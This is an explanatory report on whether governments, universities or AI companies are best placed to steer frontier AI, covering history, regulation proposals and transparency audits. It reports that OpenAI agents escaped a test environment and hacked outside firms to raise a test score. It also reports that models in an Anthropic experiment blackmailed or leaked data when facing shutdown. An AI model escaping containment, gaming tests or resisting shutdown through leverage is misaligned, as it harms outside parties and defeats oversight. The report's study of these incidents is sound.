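# Universities, governments and AI companies: which is best placed to steer advanced AI

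## What it means to steer AI, and the three institutions compared

Governments, research universities and companies all influence how artificial intelligence (AI) develops, and people disagree about which should lead. Some prefer elected governments, because AI will affect everyone. Others prefer universities, where researchers have less commercial interest in AI, or companies, which have the technology and the people who understand it best. They disagree most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In this report, AI companies are the firms that train those systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Research universities are those that carry out original research as well as teaching, whether publicly or privately funded.

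In late 2026 frontier AI systems work as agents that plan and carry out the steps needed to reach a user's goal. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, which is the main reason the question of who is best placed to steer AI has become urgent. Systems that help build their successors could leave people outside the companies less time to react, and the methods for controlling such systems are still imperfect. At least one company plans to take this much further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public and concluded that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

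Steering AI means deliberately changing which AI systems developers build, how fast they build them, under what safeguards and for whose benefit. Something like a chip shortage affects AI without steering it. Steering is the intentional part of governance. In *AI Governance*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook, Dafoe uses "governance" to cover all the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and writes that it "consists of much more than acts of governments".

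In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) use "steering" to mean guiding innovation so that it raises the demand for labour and creates better-paid jobs. In their model, steering does more good where social safety nets work badly. Its benefits at first grow as technology makes labour less valuable, but past a critical threshold they shrink, and governments do better to rely on redistributing income. A society can therefore also leave the technology unsteered and share out the proceeds afterwards.

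### Six ways of steering

Deciding who should steer AI is easier once the work is divided into tasks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) does this for international bodies, starting from the jobs that need doing, such as widening access to frontier AI. Most steering by governments, universities and companies takes one of six forms.

Building systems is the most direct way to steer AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the company decided what the system could do and would refuse to do, and everyone else reacted to a finished product.

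Funding research steers AI indirectly. In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US military, supported a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called Project MAC. About a third of the project's annual $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives attached, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Researchers could therefore largely choose which problems to work on within the field ARPA had chosen.

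Binding rules are rules people must obey or face a penalty. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, including some ways of scoring people on their social behaviour, and regulators can fine companies that break it.

Measuring and informing compel nobody, but they change what legislators, buyers and voters know. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor for this purpose. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the monitor as a way to detect weak signals of future threats in time to prepare.

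The effects of training people are slower and easy to underrate. Ilya Sutskever was a graduate student in Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto before he co-founded OpenAI.

Professional norms are the expectations that people who work on AI hold one another to without the force of law. The OECD AI Principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are a written example, with five values for those who develop and use AI and five recommendations to governments. Such norms can become more binding. Perset and colleagues note that the European Union, the United States and the United Nations now use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their own laws, rules or guidance.

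### Purpose, money and power

A first description of any institution that might steer AI should cover its formal purpose, who can remove its leaders, where its money comes from and what it can order others to do. Who can remove its leaders matters as much as the other three. Dafoe compares controlling AI with the much older problem of controlling powerful bodies such as corporations and armies, for which societies have only patchwork solutions that sometimes fail badly.

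| | Government | Research university | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal purpose | Serve the public under a constitution and laws | Create knowledge and pass it on | Earn a return for owners; some charters add a public benefit |
| Who can remove its leaders | In democracies, voters and legislatures | A governing board | A board of directors, and whoever elects that board |
| Where its money comes from | Taxes and borrowing | Tuition, government grants, gifts, endowment income, company contracts | Customers, investors and lenders |
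| What it can order others to do | Can require people and firms in its territory to obey the law, on pain of fines or prison | Can set rules for its own staff and students | Can direct its staff, set terms for customers and cut off access |

The institutions within each column vary widely. At a private university such as Stanford, a board of trustees that largely picks its own members hires and dismisses the president. At many American public universities, a governor or legislature chooses the board, which gives politicians influence over the university even if they never intervene in a research project. Private universities aren't necessarily free of government influence either, because they also depend on public grants.

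Governments differ even more. An American state such as California can pass its own AI law, but Congress can override it. China's national government has ample power over companies, but Chinese voters cannot remove its leaders in a contested election. National laws also have limited reach abroad, yet *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes the dangers of powerful AI as "global externalities", meaning harms to people in other countries.

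Unlisted companies answer to a small circle of private investors, while anyone can buy shares in listed ones. Anthropic's case suggests that listing changes who controls a company less than one might expect. Since it listed in November 2026, members of the public can own part of it, but they have little prospect of removing anyone who runs it. Under the structure it filed in October, a single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the directors, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

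Votes are only one kind of influence, though. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future leases in the filing for infrastructure and compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and study AI. A company with bills that large needs willing customers and lenders, whoever holds the votes. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are now owners too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which provides Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance part of the cost, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, and that Google invested about $10 billion. Anthropic has promised since its founding to put humanity's benefit first, and ABC News expects the new pressure for profit to test that promise (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

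### From university laboratories to companies

The companies' hold on AI is fairly recent. For most of its history AI was a university subject that governments paid for, although its early backers included companies and a private foundation. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, wrote landmark papers on chess-playing machines in 1950. He and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM then joined two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, in proposing the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The National Research Council found no government funding for the workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and firms paid their own researchers. IBM's interest soon faded, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI.

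The US military took over the funding of AI research. The Air Force had already paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic, and from 1962 ARPA turned a handful of small projects into a large field centred on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, ARPA backed well-connected groups without formal competitive review and without asking for specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had taught at MIT before working for a military contractor. At ARPA he sent MIT a great deal of government money, then went back there to run Project MAC, and later returned to ARPA for a second term.

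Congress ended some of this in 1973, when it barred the agency from funding work that had no direct relation to military needs. Haigh doubts that the years that followed were the "AI winter" of shrinking money and faith that many accounts describe. Membership of the main American association of AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest more than research, and the elite laboratories may well have suffered. Still, the figures suggest that a dominant funder could redirect its favourite laboratories without deciding the fate of the whole field, which by then had spread across many universities.

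The turn towards companies came after 2012, and it started in a university. Sutskever and another Toronto student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a program that recognises what is in a photograph, with Hinton as their adviser. Its success made deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, the standard approach to AI. At that point, a graduate student could still train a frontier system at home. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Krizhevsky used two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and the training images came from ImageNet, a collection that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li had started.

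AlexNet soon left the university. The three researchers formed a company in 2012, and Google had bought it by March 2013, as the University of Toronto announced in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). The purchase gave Google ownership of AlexNet's code. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked in 2020 about releasing the code to the public, and the museum had to work with Google for five years to make that happen.

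Academic groups released most of the significant machine learning models until 2014, according to the *2023 AI Index Report*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Companies have led since then, and by 2025 they accounted for over 90% of notable models. The research group Epoch AI lists a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, is historically significant or is highly cited.

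Academic institutions still produce most AI publications, with 68.1% of the total in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5%, as Stanford HAI reports in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry's contribution to the hundred most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Part of that drop may reflect companies publishing less of what they learn, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. In the United States and Canada, 62.75% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2024, 31.59% stayed in academia and fewer than one in twenty went into government, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Yet the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of that growth went to academia, against the trend of the previous decade.

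### Why the answer may differ from one way of steering to another

In the 1960s ARPA had the money and a few universities had the researchers, and neither could have steered the field alone. Today, too, it may take more than one institution to steer AI, because the six ways of steering it require different strengths.

Building frontier AI takes very large amounts of compute and many engineers. Making binding rules takes legal power and legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others. A laboratory's expertise doesn't give it legitimacy, and a parliament that has legitimacy may understand little of what it regulates. Lawmakers also face the pacing problem, the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules for it.

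Measuring an AI system well requires both close access to it and independence from its maker, which are hard to combine because the people with the fullest access usually work for the maker. Outsiders who rely on a company's goodwill for access risk capture, which means coming to serve the interests of those they oversee. Funding research takes patience as well as money, and the funder's aims matter because an army and a software firm would pay to study different questions. Teaching requires experts who are willing to forgo a company salary. Norms depend on the respect of the people who are supposed to follow them, and can reassure others only if the public trusts them.

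Strength in one of these can be a handicap in another. A company that builds the best systems has a stake in how tests of those systems turn out, and a professor whose grants come from a ministry may hesitate to criticize its rules. An institution can also lose control between one stage and the next. The University of Toronto trained the people who made AlexNet, but it had no authority over how Google or OpenAI later used their skills.

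## The case for governments

Supporters of government leadership usually make three claims: only states have political legitimacy, only states can pass laws, and part of a state's job is to supply public goods, such as flood defences or protection from epidemics, which benefit everybody whether or not they have paid. In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung accepted all three claims but argued that AI companies should lead at first, because technology develops faster than regulation, governments have limited expertise and national laws have limited reach.

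The case for governments is stronger when AI companies are racing one another. The companies then face a collective action problem, in which each gains by pressing ahead although all would be better off if all held back.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two firms have each finished a powerful model and must choose whether to release it now or delay it for more safety testing. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the firm.

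| | Firm B delays | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A delays | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A releases | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by delaying. A is therefore one point better off releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

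A law can change these payoffs by penalising early release. If a firm expects a penalty of 1.5 for releasing early, releasing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get if both firms delayed. Releasing alongside its rival is worth 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by delaying while its rival releases. Any expected penalty above 1 is enough, because releasing early gains a firm only 1 whatever its rival does. Both firms then delay, each gets 3, and neither pays a penalty.

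The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of enforcement. A fine of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement comes to 0.5, so both firms still release. If better inspection raises the chance to three in ten, the expected penalty is 1.5 and they wait.

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish a rival for breaking a promise, and some restraint may be possible without any law. That restraint becomes harder to sustain as more companies join the race, or if one of them thinks taking the lead once could be enough to win. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

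The table also includes only the two firms. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran the test. Two AI firms could be content with their own payoffs while others were harmed, so the duty to provide public goods matters as well as the power to punish.

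People who want government to lead have different roles in mind. It could make the rules, examine AI models as an expert, or own or direct a frontier project.

### Government as rule-maker

Much of the pressure for rules in 2026 has come from inside the companies. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

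The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned, much as in the two-firm example, that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and included a count of signatures. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories were a small minority, but they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an indefinite ban on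 AI development might become necessary, while another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping at all. A third, Jason Wolfe, wanted democratic processes to set the pace of progress, and pointed out that the public can't decide anything without information about what companies are training and using internally.

Amodei went further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological attacks. The government could then block a release, or even a training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Outside evaluators would work inside each company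 with roughly the access of an employee.

The other two elements concern speed. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement. For this, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put it at 60 to 90 days. The other element would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

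Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. The difference is roughly what one would expect from the two-firm example, since a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, and he believes it can be built safely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban the most powerful systems. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The ban would also cover any system that could plan and carry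 out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. Penalties on that scale could deter even with patchy enforcement. In the two-firm example, a penalty of 100 deters if the chance of enforcement is above one in a hundred. The definition is a bigger problem, because a system needs only to match people across many tasks to fall under it, and some models already on sale arguably do.

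Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, argue partly that AI companies have broken their promises. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards, but the sponsors see no meaningful steps to back this up. That is somewhat harsh on OpenAI, which paused training of its own models after the July breach. Sanders also says that the American people and people throughout the world must determine the future of AI. This argument applies even to careful companies, because none can claim to have asked the public. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear at the announcement how much support the bill would attract.

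Elections give voters some control over AI policy. Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that midterm voters had made clear they were unhappy about AI, and she expects Democrats to regulate more actively than Republicans have. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

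A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to reward its friends. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, raised this danger after the Trump administration used export controls in June to remove two Anthropic models from public access. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the example of an administration that secretly lets one party's national committee use the latest models before an election and shuts out the other party's. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

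The think tank still wants government to have the power to restrict models. It suggests that Congress let the president do so temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A temporary power makes sense because it lets officials act on an urgent danger before a court has heard the case, without making their first judgement final.

### Government as expert examiner

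Officials will struggle to write or enforce rules if they can't tell what a model can do. Cohen argues for "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies", and several governments have tried to build it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier AI. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which was called CAISSI by November 2026.

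Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of its US counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has about $15 million this year. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, doubted in 2018 that governments knew enough about technology to lead. Her move to AISI suggests that a government can overcome some of its ignorance by hiring the right people, though it has to find the money.

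Neither body can order a company to do anything. CAISI has skilled staff, including the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, but the companies and the rest of the US government can ignore its findings, and the White House has at times sidelined it.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wants the United States to be able to do what AISI does. One bill in Congress would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice.

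Examiners are most useful when someone else can act on what they find. They make the government more likely to detect a breach, which raises the expected penalty even if the fine stays the same. Amodei's outline combines examination and enforcement for this reason, with mandatory tests and a power to block models that fail them.

### Government as owner or director

The most far-reaching proposal is for government to run the development of frontier AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. The government would direct and fund the work through long contracts with private companies, much as ARPA had once paid universities. The commission's main reason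 was competition with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that start-ups could not protect such technology from foreign spies, and that decisions about it belonged in a government chain of command.

A single national project would end the race between domestic companies, because they would all answer to the same government. It would not ease the race between countries, and might intensify it. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, also compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, but as a warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A government that builds AI also has an interest in its systems passing its own tests. Some proposals for multinational projects try to address the rivalry between countries, but neither Amodei's outline nor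 the Sanders and Casar summary would put a government in charge of building frontier AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply with its rules and start-ups could not.

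The objection is that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. Suppose that risk assessments and audits cost $5 million a year. That would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. A large company might therefore welcome strict rules as a way to keep out competitors. Sacks also attacked a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put this threshold at about a hundredth of the figure for leading models. The rules could therefore apply to developers well behind the frontier.

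This is a good argument against a low threshold, but a much weaker one against rules for the largest developers. Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and a law with a high enough threshold would exempt the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect. Some safety advocates don't want to exempt them all, arguing that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Regulating those models would impose some of the burden on small developers that worries Sacks, although a government could reduce it by paying for the tests.

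Others share the suspicion of the companies' motives and conclude that government should do more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. He thinks regulation should change what the market rewards, and he opposes letting the industry police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao say it is a ruse when the companies ask for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids rivals to collude. If the companies are acting out of self-interest, that is a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. It is also hard to see how a bill that threatens to dissolve AI companies would serve their interests.

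Sacks proposed an alternative in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and should stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he would leave the rest to market pressure and product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm their products cause.

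An agreement between two AI companies would be hard to enforce, since neither could make the other keep its word. Liability is more promising. Like a fine, the threat of damages gives companies a financial reason to avoid causing harm, and it spares start-ups the cost of getting approval in advance. It is also a government power, because courts enforce it. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest harms.

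### Developers in other countries

A government can't order a foreign company to delay a release in that company's own country. Suppose firm B is abroad and the expected penalty of 1.5 applies only to firm A. B releases, as before. A now delays, because delaying gives it 1 and releasing would give it 0.5. The law has cut A's payoff from 2 to 1 and raised B's from 2 to 4. American companies and policymakers fear this outcome, with China in B's place.

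One proposal is to slow China's AI development. Amodei would block China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and remote data centres. He would also tighten security around American models and crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. These measures could give American companies time to be careful, but they wouldn't make Chinese models safer.

Governments can also set conditions for anyone who sells in their territory, as the European Union does with its AI Act. This gives them some influence over foreign companies that want to sell there. It does little to control models that people can download freely or that a developer keeps for its own research.

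The remaining option is agreements between governments. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and would also use export controls. These two measures may conflict, since a country cut off from chips has less reason to trust the terms it is offered.

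American states face a similar problem. In a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated pacing "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe. They had to appeal to the companies to work together because no state can impose a common pace on every company.

The limited reach of national law is more a reason to want treaties than to prefer another institution. Universities and companies have even less authority over foreign developers, and they can't make treaties. A treaty would have to make early release as unattractive to foreign developers as national law makes it to domestic ones, which would require inspections that each country trusts.

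## The case for universities

Governments can compel AI companies, but officials often know less about AI than the people they regulate. Company researchers know more, but their employers have products to sell. Supporters of a larger role for universities say that academics have the knowledge without the commercial stake. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, studies how societies adapt to new technologies. In ASU Future of Being Human's *Universities need to step up their AGI game*, he argues that universities must decide whether to be leaders or bystanders as OpenAI's Sam Altman and others push towards a future in which AI changes everything.

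Supporters say universities are free to publish, can pursue long-term research, house many disciplines, train much of the AI workforce, and have no product to sell. They differ on how universities should use these strengths. Some want them to build public alternatives to the companies' models. Others want them to examine those models independently, or to educate people and bring the various parties together. Someone who thinks professors would examine models well may still doubt that universities should try to build a rival to ChatGPT.

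### What universities have contributed

Freedom to publish matters because researchers can build on open results instead of repeating the work. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four leaders of Stanford HAI, warns that companies are giving up open publication. It says that Google DeepMind now delays some papers by six months and that OpenAI increasingly prefers blog posts to peer-reviewed papers. Its examples of open work include FlashAttention, a method that speeds up a central calculation in language models. Hollis Robbins's essay *Universities would prefer not to*, though otherwise scathing about universities, credits Stanford with the method and calls it foundational. But the HAI paper's examples also include TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software tools that came from Google and Facebook, so companies can be open too, though they may stop when openness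 is no longer profitable.

Deep learning shows the value of supporting research that takes decades. In the 1980s, researchers published the backpropagation algorithm, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its layers. Hinton's group at the University of Toronto was still working on such networks when it produced AlexNet in 2012. Few companies would have paid for 25 years of research before seeing that result.

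In University Affairs' *Universities must steer AI in the public interest*, the provost of Toronto Metropolitan University argues that engineers, historians, philosophers and lawyers can together see consequences of AI that no single discipline or corporation can. For example, thirteen independent experts, including computer scientists and law professors, wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks of AI, and Google has since included that risk in its safety framework. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, take Google's addition as evidence that the code affects what companies disclose.

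Without universities to train researchers, the Chinese company DeepSeek would have had far fewer people to hire. Robbins cites a Hoover Institution analysis of the 356 researchers on the company's main papers. Of those with known affiliations, 53.5% had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

Universities have no product to sell, which is most useful when someone has to judge the companies. The Toronto provost accepts that companies have ethical responsibilities but thinks that markets reward speed and scale, which makes it hard for companies to keep reflecting on those responsibilities. Looi Chee Kit and Wong Lung Hsiang go further in Nanyang Technological University's *Why higher education cannot leave AI governance to industry* (2025). They start with an experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen leading models in simulated companies. Several resorted to blackmail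 or leaked confidential information when faced with being shut down. Looi and Wong want universities to keep people in charge of any AI system that handles sensitive data or decisions, and to stress-test such systems before using them widely.

Anthropic ran this experiment and published the results, which counts a little against their argument because it shows that companies can produce evidence against their own products. But academics have the advantage that no employer with a product to protect decides whether they may publish such evidence.

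### Building public alternatives

Building public models would be the most direct way for universities to steer AI. The Stanford paper proposes open models and datasets that anyone can use for research and teaching, along with research centres in several countries that would share leadership, staff, data and compute.

A conference hosted by the University at Buffalo in June 2026 produced a similar plan, the Buffalo Statement for Public AI, which calls for public AI infrastructure built in partnership with universities. The statement concedes that universities can't outspend the technology companies and says they must "out purpose them" instead. *AI's role as public resource* (2026), the university's own account, presents the event as an attempt to get beyond theory.

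Universities would need far more compute than they have, as well as professional software engineers and funding that lasts longer than a typical grant. The Stanford paper acknowledges that universities don't have enough compute or data, or the right mix of researchers and engineers, to train students for work on large models. Universities would also have to compete for staff with companies such as Meta, which reportedly offered some top researchers packages of about $100 million.

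Reid (2026), a professor of digital rhetoric, doubts in *Post Hoc Public AI* that the Buffalo plan amounts to steering. The statement asks the public to help steer AI, but also says that the purposes of universities and companies need not compete. Reid wonders how universities can steer the industry by adopting a purpose that doesn't compete with it. Reid also thinks the argument looks circular. AI becomes public when public institutions take part in it, and they must take part because public AI requires them to.

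This is a fair criticism of the statement, but a public model could still influence companies in two ways. Customers might switch to it, but only if it were nearly as good as the companies' own models. Researchers could also use it to study things that companies keep secret, such as how the choice of training data changes a model's behaviour, and a much smaller model may be enough for that. Robbins points out that building a small model or adapting an existing one takes a few hundred specialised chips, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Developers have already trained a small model on old books from Harvard's library. The plan is therefore more convincing as a way to support research than as a way to compete with OpenAI.

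### Examining the companies

Universities could help steer AI as examiners, by measuring systems and informing others of the results. *White Paper for Universities on Navigating Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystems*, by Weuts, Billones and colleagues, published by the Asia-Europe Foundation, suggests that universities could audit AI systems for bias. They would also certify that developers had collected their data ethically and that their models were aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend.

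A certifier would need close access to the models, people able to test them, and confidence that a company wouldn't cut off or sue a critic. Academics have little of this now. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 only five of thirteen prominent developers disclosed giving outside researchers free credits to use their models. Only IBM published enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

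The Foundation Model Transparency Index works around the problem by examining what companies disclose. In October 2023, a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored ten companies that make foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The team used 100 indicators worth one point each, such as whether the company revealed how much hardware it had used to train its main model. The average score was 37, and the best was 54, which Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* described as unimpressive.

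For the second edition of the Index, in May 2024, the team asked companies to report on their own practices, and fourteen did. The average score rose to 58. Every company that the team had also scored in 2023 made something new public, and several disclosed for the first time how much computation had gone into their main models. The average rose partly because the new method let companies earn points for information they had never published before, though getting them to publish it was the purpose of the Index.

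Wan and colleagues report that the work also informed the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act and a bill in Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. They are describing their own influence, which calls for some caution, though Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, was one of the thirteen people who wrote the EU's Code of Practice.

In 2025 the average transparency score fell from 58 to about 40. Stanford HAI concluded in its annual AI Index that AI companies had become less transparent, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The team that scores the companies had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

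The mix of companies changed too. The team scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the compute and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

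The researchers therefore compiled reports on six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. They also had an AI agent search the same material. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. Such tools could make independent examination much cheaper. But they can't find what a company has never published, and people still had to check what the agent had found.

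Even in 2025 the Index prompted some new disclosures. Eight of the thirteen companies now explain how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with some of those explanations. Earlier researchers had found that eleven of sixteen companies that promised the Biden administration to secure their models had published nothing about how they did so.

### Educating and convening

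The most modest proposal is that universities should teach people about AI, develop professional norms, and bring together those who build AI, use it and are affected by it. This needs little equipment, but it requires teachers who understand current AI and participants who trust the university hosting them.

Neil Lawrence and Jessica Montgomery lead ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme. In *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, they support their case with two British failures. Horizon was the Post Office accounting system whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of branch managers, and Lorenzo was a troubled system for hospital records. In both cases, they write, the designers understood too little about how people worked, and users had no effective way to report problems. In its annual report (ai@cam, 2025), the programme complains that communities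 affected by AI have little say in its development.

Their main example is a project in which planners in and around Cambridge are working with universities on AI tools that analyse public comments on proposed developments. The tools could cut the staff time needed from over a year to two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers and the National Health Service in the east of England also built models that helped hospital leaders allocate resources. Projects like these steer what AI is used for and who benefits, but they have little effect on how fast OpenAI or Google trains new models.

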